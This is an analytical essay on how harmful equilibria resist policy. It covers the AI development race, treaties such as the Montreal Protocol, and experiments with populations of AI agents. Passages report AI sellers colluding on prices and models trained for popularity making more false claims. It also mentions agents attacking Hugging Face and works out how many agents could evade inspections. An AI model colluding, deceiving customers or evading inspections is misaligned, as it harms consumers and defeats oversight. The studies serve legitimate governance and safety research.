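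Kennedy and Read also consider whether the contrast between drugs and vaccines might be misleading, because researchers may have only managed to make vaccines against pathogens that vary little. HIV and malaria, whose pathogens vary a lot, have proved very difficult to vaccinate against. Kennedy and Read think their explanation would also account for this pattern, but the history of successful vaccines can't rule out some selection of easy cases.

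### Reacting before the rule exists

Unlike bacteria, which can't respond to a drug before it is used, people can respond to a policy before it starts. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this fact to criticise economic forecasting. Forecasters predicted the effects of new policies from estimates of how people had behaved in the past. But people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so when policy changes, their decisions change too and the old estimates become unreliable. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

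One of his examples is a tax credit that makes machines cheaper for companies. Suppose a machine costs 100, interest is 14% a year, and 15% of the machine wears out each year. A company that buys one now and sells what remains a year later spends 114 including interest and gets back 85, so a year's use costs 29. Now suppose there is no credit today but a one-in-five chance that the government will introduce a credit of 10 next year. The expected resale value falls to 83.30, because buyers might be able to buy new machines for 90 by then. The expected cost of a year's use rises to 30.70, and some companies will put off buying.

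| Policy | Cost of using a machine for a year |
|---|---|
| No credit, and none expected | 29.00 |
| No credit yet, one-in-five chance of one next year | 30.70 |
| Credit of 10 this year only | 17.60 |
| Permanent credit of 10 | 26.10 |

The credit reduces investment before it takes effect. When it then arrives for a single year, companies hurry to use it. The cost falls by 13.10, about 4.5 times the fall of 2.90 under a permanent credit that nobody expected. Lucas made this comparison himself, leaving out taxes on profits, and concluded that a temporary credit could stimulate investment several times as much as the standard estimates implied. He acknowledged that the ratio would probably be smaller if companies took longer than a year to adjust.

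None of these companies cares about total investment or coordinates with the others. Similarly, if AI developers expect a law that requires safety tests from January, each may have a reason to release an untested system in December.

Warning people also makes their responses easier to predict. Lucas argued that economists can forecast responses to a policy only when people understand the rule the government is following. If officials change policy without any known pattern, people behave unpredictably while they work out what is happening. A regulator who faces separate competitors can therefore announce a rule and estimate how they will respond from what each stands to gain. A hostile collective gets the same warning but can use the time to organise joint opposition.

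### What a shared goal adds

These cases show that collectives can adapt without representing an outcome. Thieves in Bogotá adapted for private gain, and penicillin-resistant bacteria spread without anything that could count as a goal. Groups with a collective goal might still adapt faster, deal with more unfamiliar countermeasures, and accept losses that no member would accept alone.

This evidence gives little support to the claim about speed. The terrorism estimates don't include a delay to compare with the six years for penicillin, and Lucas's companies react before the policy begins. They are fast because they foresee the policy, which a person acting alone can also do. Coordination may even slow a group down if its members have to agree on a response first.

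Unfamiliar countermeasures do give planners an advantage over selection. A pathogen that needs several mutations at once will probably never get them unless each is useful by itself. A planner can prepare several changes that are worthless separately and then use them together. The September 11 attacks required trained pilots and several teams of hijackers, each of which would have achieved much less without the others. But a single company can also plan this way for its own profit, as the developers who hid their skipped tests did.

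A collective goal makes the most difference when members must make sacrifices jointly, as in the five-developer game. The networks Sandler describes share resources and people for attacks that no member could carry out alone. Payments, threats and deception can produce some of the same sacrifices, but somebody has to organise those as well.

An equilibrium can adapt without any of this only if some participants have something else to try, such as a mutation for bacteria or another street they know for thieves. The alternative also has to benefit whoever takes it up, which is why the Bogotá thieves moved while many of the women in London gave up. Adaptation also takes time, because some participants have to find an alternative that works and others have to copy it, as the slow response to the Afghan opium ban suggests.

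Large populations of AI agents could greatly speed up the search for ways around countermeasures. Suppose each agent makes one attempt to evade an inspection, with a 1% chance of success. A lone agent would almost certainly fail, but with 1,000 agents the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99.99%. If agents can copy a method that works, only one has to discover it. Adding a second, independent inspection that is just as hard to evade would reduce the chance for 1,000 agents to about 10%, for much the same reason that resistance to a vaccine with many targets is rare. The second inspection would help much less against a group that can work on each inspection separately and then combine the answers.

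## What it has taken to move harmful equilibria by policy

The claim that an equilibrium is easy to redirect fits Sweden's change of driving side much better than Afghanistan's opium ban. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single day, 3 September 1967. Although 83% of voters had opposed the switch in a referendum twelve years earlier, it lasted because driving on the left is dangerous once everyone else drives on the right. The opium ban is harder to maintain because a farmer who expects others to obey it can hope to sell poppies at a higher price.

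### When an announcement is enough

Sweden had a coordination problem. Driving on the left and driving on the right were both stable, because each driver wanted to use the same side as everyone else. In a coordination problem, a believable announcement that everyone will switch is enough, and the new equilibrium maintains itself. In a prisoner's dilemma, such as the five-developer game, trust that others will comply isn't enough, and something must keep removing the gain from breaking the rule.

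The developers' game would become a coordination problem if insurers paid every developer 3 a round, but only in rounds when all five are careful. A developer would still gain 2 by being hasty if any of the others were hasty. But if the other four were all careful, being careful would be worth 1 more than being hasty. The game would therefore have two equilibria, one where all five developers are careful and one where all five are hasty.

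Leaving all-hasty takes a lot of trust, though. If a developer thinks that each of the other four will be careful with probability *q*, independently of one another, it expects haste to gain it 2 − 3*q*⁴. This is positive until *q* reaches about 90%. The same calculation for other numbers of developers gives:

| Developers | Confidence each needs in each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 90% |
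| 20 | 98% |

Without the insurers, the developers need enforcement. Inside a country a regulator can fine them, but governments have no regulator above them, so they have to punish one another. Suppose all five developers start out careful and threaten to return to haste forever if anyone cheats. A cheater gains 2 a round until the others find out, and then gets −2 a round instead of 0. If each developer values a payoff next round at 90% of the same payoff now, cheating leaves it worse off as long as the others respond within six rounds. If haste earned 4 instead of 3, they would have to respond within two. So restraint between governments depends on how quickly they can detect cheating and how much they give up by being careful. The threat also can't deter a cheater who could win permanently before anyone noticed.

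### Replacing CFCs

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. In 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required developed countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required developed countries to stop producing CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to stop by 2010. According to the UN Environment Programme, countries have now phased out about 99% of the substances that the treaty controls.

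The United States had an unusually strong reason to act. According to Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been $1,363 billion, or about 65 times the cost, so on those figures it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

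Companies also came to support regulation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had scaled back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986, an American industry group of CFC producers and users accepted the idea of international limits. DuPont had a good chance of selling the substitutes, and the treaty would create customers for them.

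Countries with less to gain could have stayed outside the Montreal Protocol and sold CFCs to one another, so it restricted trade between members and non-members. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this made countries want to join once enough others had. In the example of the five developers, suppose a developer gains 2 by staying out of a safety agreement but loses 0.8 for each member that refuses to deal with it. If two others have joined, it would lose 1.6 by staying out, so it still does. If three have joined, it would lose 2.4, so it joins too. Full membership and no membership are then both stable, and the trade measure has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. The protocol also took effect only after 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Richer members later set up a fund to cover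 developing countries' extra costs.

The phase-out still needed policing decades later. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, since 2012. Rigby and colleagues (2019) used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese foam manufacturers using the gas because it was cheap. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that, after the discovery and a crackdown, global emissions fell by 26% between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the rise.

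The foam makers adapted much as the developers who hid their haste did, each for its own profit. Their evasion failed because CFC-11 mixes into the atmosphere, where monitoring stations can measure it without anyone's permission. Scientists still took about six years to report the increase. That was soon enough for a gas that does its damage over decades, but a similar delay might be far too long for AI.

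### Nuclear arsenals

The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated it at about 12,200 in January 2025, a fall of more than 80%. The United States and the Soviet Union achieved this with no authority above them, but it helped that the two of them owned nearly all of the warheads.

Treaties explain only part of the fall. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that their country would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, with no treaty or inspections. The Cold War was ending, so neither side lost much by giving up weapons meant for a war in Europe. The withdrawals are therefore only weak evidence that policy can redirect an arms race while the rivalry behind it continues.

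New START, which took effect in 2011, is better evidence on enforcement. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two largest nuclear powers with no binding limit on their strategic weapons. Each now has less protection against the other's cheating, though expiry doesn't force either to build more, and in September 2025 Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. Both also have to consider China, whose stockpile SIPRI estimates grew from about 500 warheads to at least 600 during 2024.

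The Montreal Protocol and New START are well known because they went well for a long time, but other efforts have failed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, and the programme was easier to hide than missile silos. Governments have negotiated over climate change since the early 1990s, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than 60% since 1990. The two successful treaties therefore show that policy can redirect a harmful equilibrium under favourable conditions, but not how often it does.

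### AI developers ask for a rule

Nobody knows yet how the AI race will end, so nobody can have chosen it for its outcome. Some participants say they are trapped in it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing that automation. The signatories include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientist of its rival OpenAI.

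Their comments don't all describe the same game. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which would be true of both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination problem. John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Common knowledge can solve a coordination problem by itself, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player would still have a reason to defect.

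Anthropic's record suggests that promises to act alone are fragile. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The other was a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei described the agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective". His fear of a group of machines with a goal was therefore part of why he asked for a change in an equilibrium among companies.

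Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind supported his call, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators too.

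On 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation and announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that no particular incident caused it. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Smaller research projects are continuing, so the company will make up some of the lost time.

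The law he has in mind would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and let regulators block a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities. It would also make a company that trained a much more capable model wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. A wait like this directly reduces the gain from haste, because finishing a model early is worth less if the model can't immediately help build the next one.

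A developer in the one-round game would never volunteer for a delay, so Anthropic's payoffs must differ from the game's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) attributes the difference to what he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. If he is right, safety benefits a developer even before any law exists. Investors didn't punish the delay, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but shares move for many reasons, and the same essay also described the company's progress in writing its own software.

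Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to matter, and that staying there encourages its rivals to race too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. That acceleration and the influence of Anthropic's example could cancel out, and nobody has measured either.

OpenAI replied within hours. *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Developers in a coordination problem lack exactly this information,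 but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need to face a penalty. UA.News points out that OpenAI didn't explain what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

The reply also proposes measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that always gives it a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. But the result depends on the text and on how a developer divides it into pieces. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, so perplexity isn't yet the AI equivalent of measuring CFC-11 in the air. A developer close to a threshold would also have a reason to choose whichever calculation kept it below.

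### A race in which everyone wants a rule

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to one another.

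Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose safety *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *d* raises its chance of finishing first by *d*/*μ*, and finishing first instead of a rival is worth *es*. But it also adds *d* to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* when it would have won anyway. The gain *esd*/*μ* equals the loss *d*/*n* when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), so this is the equilibrium, or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* = 1, the results are:

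| Teams | Enmity | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

Now suppose an enforceable rule requires full safety from every team. Each team's score falls by the same amount, so each is as likely to win as before, and the disasters stop. Each team should therefore ask for the rule, even if it hates the others.

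Teams have less reason to agree to a rule if they know who is ahead. With two teams and maximum enmity, the one behind is sure to lose under a rule that applies equally to both. It then gets 0, the same as in a disaster, so it has no reason to support the rule. Without a rule, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The average lead between two random teams is a third of the range, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found more generally that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Publishing perplexity results could have this effect without a rule, but enforcing a threshold would require some such measurement.

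The model assumes that safety always slows a team down, that nobody can retaliate, and that customers and recruits don't reward care. The Race to the Top contradicts the last assumption. The model also assumes a single winner, whereas AI companies have so far shared the market. Its prediction that competitors will ask for a binding rule is probably more useful than its percentages.

### Promises and antitrust law

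On 29 September, executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord creates no legal requirement, though it states that one might eventually make sense. It also does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

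If developers mainly doubt one another's intentions, independent audits could help, provided the companies publish results that rivals can compare. But the accord does not penalize a company that benefits from rushing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies could write a stricter agreement themselves, but American antitrust law may forbid it. Two petrol stations that keep undercutting each other are also in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would welcome an agreement to charge more, but it would hurt their customers. The Sherman Act therefore prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such a restriction. If the court decided that the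 agreement's only purpose was to limit output, a safety justification probably wouldn't save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each set its own timetable.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said two days after the essay that his company wouldn't wait for an exemption.

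Officials and lawyers disagree about whether the companies need one. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Jonathan Kanter, who used to run it, both think existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. That article adds that the government's guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, a possible model, doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development. Legislation would avoid much of the difficulty, because companies can obey a law without making an agreement with their rivals.

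### The dispute over China

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei writes that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He also says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

If every waiting period delayed the next American model by its full length while Chinese developers kept up their pace, two 90-day waits or three 60-day waits would use up a six-month lead. The real delay would be shorter, since companies could do other work while they waited. Chip restrictions might also lengthen the lead.

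Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

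Lifland's plan makes most sense if the two countries have a coordination problem. *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that they do. Its game-theoretic analysis assumes that both governments are rational and that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A country about to fall behind might then start a war to stop its rival, and the winner of the race might lose control of its own system. Each government should therefore prefer joint restraint to a race, as long as it trusts the other to hold back. An American pause could give China some reason for that trust. If China's leaders would rather race even while the United States waits, the pause only gives up part of the American lead.

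There is little public evidence about which description is right. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly. A government could allow that editorial whether it feared a trap or preferred to race. Verification would matter in either case, and would be harder than counting missile silos, because an outside observer can't easily tell what a data centre is computing. The American government has at least taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

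### Who benefits from slowing down

Amodei's request for a law resembles the behaviour of the trapped developers in the invented example, who were willing to pay to keep the rule. The collective in that example, whose goal was speed, paid to have the rule repealed. Companies that ask the government to bind them don't look like members of such a collective.

It also resembles what a cartel would want. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply.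 It also questions how independent the evaluators would be, since Anthropic is paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

The details of the proposal fit this reading less well. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the rules would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier, including Anthropic but not most start-ups. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The request is also not new, since Amodei recommended testing and auditing to a Senate committee in 2023. However, Anthropic made the proposal eleven days after a stock market flotation that raised $81 billion, so it has commercial reasons to look responsible, and Congress could change the details.

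A selfish motive wouldn't necessarily make the rule a bad one. DuPont stood to profit from substitutes for CFCs, and its support helped protect the ozone layer. It matters more whether the rule would still reduce the danger if every company complied only as far as it had to.

Some participants don't accept that they are in a trap. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the September essay without endorsing it. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argues that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models because consumers won't buy dangerous products. This could be true of faults that customers notice. It is less convincing for a small chance of catastrophe, because most of the victims would never have been customers of the company responsible.

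Others may prefer the race. Alberto reports that Trump rejected the slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI wins". If he means that a race America wins is better than joint restraint, he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, and explaining one to him won't help. People who think this way don't have to organise to keep the race going. A president can decline to support a law, and any large developer that carries on at full speed gives the others a reason to do the same.

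## Experiments on changing the rules for populations of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a market or a game played by AI agents under different rules as often as they like, which they can't do with the AI race. They can also record every move, which removes much of the guesswork involved in studying hijackers and coca growers. Most of these studies only observe what agents do when left alone. A few also change the rules and check whether the harmful outcome comes back.

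### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues ran an influential early experiment in which simple learning programs acted as competing sellers. Each round, a program set its price based on the previous round's prices and recorded its profit. Over time, it chose profitable prices more often. The programs couldn't exchange messages and weren't programmed to cooperate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, pairs of programs were charging well above the competitive price and typically earning 70 to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made.

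The economists then forced one program to undercut its rival for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, and over the next several rounds both prices climbed back to roughly their earlier level. The high price was therefore self-restoring, even though nothing in either program represented high prices for both. Each program stored only estimates of its own future profit at each price it might charge. The behavior may also have been less strategic than it looked. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) notes later work suggesting that some patterns of this kind arise because programs explore too few alternatives.

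A forced price cut is a brief shock, like the one-round court order to the five developers. A lasting change of rules is a harder test, and Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest simulated one in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023). An online marketplace can reward a price cut with more customers because it decides which sellers they see. In the simulations, rewarding the cheapest seller in each round wasn't always enough. It worked better to let a seller that cut its price keep the advantage in later rounds, as long as its price stayed low. Rivals then can't win the customers straight back by matching the cut, so they have less power to punish it. The sellers' pricing programs adapted to this rule too, but they settled on lower prices.

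Sellers that run on language models need no such training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that such sellers quickly reached high prices without any instruction to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high prices went. The researchers traced part of the effect to the models' concern about starting a price war, which each seller could have out of self-interest.

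### Fines for language-model firms

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a remedy on language models, in a market that Lin and colleagues had studied in 2024. Two firms each make two products. The first firm can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. Each round, both firms decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price is 100 minus half the total amount of it on sale.

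| What the firms do | Price | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Compete in both products (the equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 each |
| Make only their cheaper product, 60 units each | 70 | 1,800 each |
| One firm also makes 20 units of the other's product | 70 and 60 | 2,000 for that firm, 1,200 for the other |

Dividing the market is a prisoner's dilemma that costs customers money, like the agreement between the two petrol stations. Lin and colleagues report ten runs with these costs, and in all ten, firms run by GPT models came to specialise in the product they could make more cheaply.

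It's less clear that this hurt anyone. The firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both do that, the price is 57.5, which is lower than the equilibrium price, and each firm makes slightly less profit than it would by competing. Some specialisation is also efficient, because each firm makes what it can make more cheaply.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues nevertheless treat specialisation as the main sign of collusion. They score each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and each market's concentration exceed their equilibrium levels. The 80-and-5 split would score 4, or "severe". They tested each set of rules in 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash for the firms, in matching or mixed pairs.

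| | No rules | Written ban on collusion | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban, a fixed text in each firm's instructions, made little difference. With GPT-5 Mini on both sides, the average score even rose, from 2.93 to 3.60. Under the third set of rules, a monitoring program issued warnings, then fined a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and in extreme cases suspended it. Firms that divided the market perfectly would each earn 356 more per round than if they competed. With that much to gain, a 35% fine would deter a firm only if it expected to be fined more than 56% of the time. For a 100% fine, the threshold would be 20%.

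The improvement fits the view that separate agents follow their payoffs. But the monitoring program also sent firms a notice each round with their current status and advice on how to recover, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement came from the fines alone. The program also fined the same patterns that the researchers used for scoring, so a firm that raised prices some other way might have avoided the fine without affecting the score.

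Deterrence was far from complete, since the program issued 427 fines, nearly five per run. Nobody tested whether the firms would divide the market again if the fines were removed. There were also only two firms, and they couldn't talk to each other, so they had little opportunity for the joint counter-moves available to a collective, such as splitting a fine.

### Conventions and tipping points

Some outcomes come back because everyone expects everyone else to keep to them, as with the side of the road Swedes drive on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how groups of AI agents settle on such a convention. They ran 24 copies of one language model and repeatedly paired two at random. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if they picked the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't.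 An agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions never mentioned a group.

The groups still agreed on a single letter, and so did groups of 200. This is a nearly pure invisible-hand outcome, because the agents didn't know there was a population.

The groups were more likely to agree on some letters than others. In one test with only the letters Q and M, agents that ran on Llama 3.1 had no clear preference in their first meeting, picking M 51% of the time, but by the third meeting they picked it 56% of the time. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Such small asymmetries accumulated until the groups strongly favoured one letter, and a test of agents without any history would have missed them.

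After a group had agreed on a letter, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter even without any committed agents, so their agreement on that letter wasn't stable to begin with.

People seem to be more consistent, though the human evidence covers fewer conditions. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, researchers paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm, then brought in confederates. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports that minorities above a critical size could consistently overturn the established behaviour. Ashery and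 colleagues put that size at about 25%.

A minority can win because agents with short memories respond to their own recent encounters. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever letter most of its last five partners used. When 25% of the group uses the new letter, an agent that keeps the old one still matches three times out of four. But about 10% of the other agents will have met mostly users of the new letter, so they switch. The next agents are then more likely to meet the new letter, and the change spreads.

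| Committed agents | Eventual share using the new letter |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 100% |

In this simplified model, the tipping point is about 17%. Real language models don't follow such a simple rule, which may be one reason their thresholds differ so much. The simplified model does show how an equilibrium can be easier to move than its payoffs suggest, because a temporary change in what people experience can be enough, although it wouldn't have been for the five developers.

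These groups had no reason to defend a letter, and they couldn't have shunned the newcomers anyway, because agents received no information about who their partners were. The experiment therefore can't show how a group that cared about its convention would respond to infiltrators. It does suggest that anyone able to add agents to a group could sometimes redirect it with little effort, for good or bad purposes.

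### Winning an audience with false claims

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied the effects of training language models to win customers, voters or readers. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election statements and social media posts based on real products, candidates and news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In the variant shown below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

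The trained models competed against their untrained versions, and a third language model checked their messages for false claims. The gain is the trained model's share of wins minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
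| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception mostly rose with popularity, but less than the paper's summary suggests. The "188.6% more disinformation" it reports is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's posts were an exception and became more accurate. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

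A typical false claim was modest. Before training, a model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention the material. After training, the model praised the case's soft silicone, which wasn't in the product description. The models had instructions to stay truthful, but pitches with appealing details won more often, and training made the model more likely to write them. Ofria's simulated organisms evolved in much the same way.

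The sellers' incentives resemble the fish farmers'. On these figures, a seller whose Llama model has had the training would win about 56 of every 100 customers from a rival whose model hasn't. If the rival trains its model too, the advantage nearly disappears. When El and Zou matched this Llama model against one trained without the audience's comments, it won 50.5% of the sales contests. Both trained models made slightly more false claims than the untrained one. The contests compared already trained models, so they can't show whether further rounds of training would keep increasing false claims, as in the race to the bottom that El and Zou warn about.

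They also didn't test any countermeasure other than the instruction to be truthful. A simple one would be to remove winning pitches that contain false claims from the training data. The model might then become honest, or it might learn to mislead customers without stating anything false. The pitches it wrote after training already included vague praise such as "high-quality materials".

### Too many agents for one resource

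Neil Johnson (2026) reports in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that whether more capable agents avoid an outcome that hurts all of them depends on how scarce a shared resource is. In his experiment, seven agents each decided every round whether to use a resource or stay out. The resource could serve between one and six of them at once, and the agents didn't know its capacity. An agent scored a point for using the resource when there was room or for staying out when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point. The agents ran on language models small enough that they might fit in a car or a medical device.

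Johnson compared simple agents with others that ran on different models, learned from their scores, or formed groups with similar agents. When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest ones overloaded it least often. With more room, the most sophisticated ones did best.

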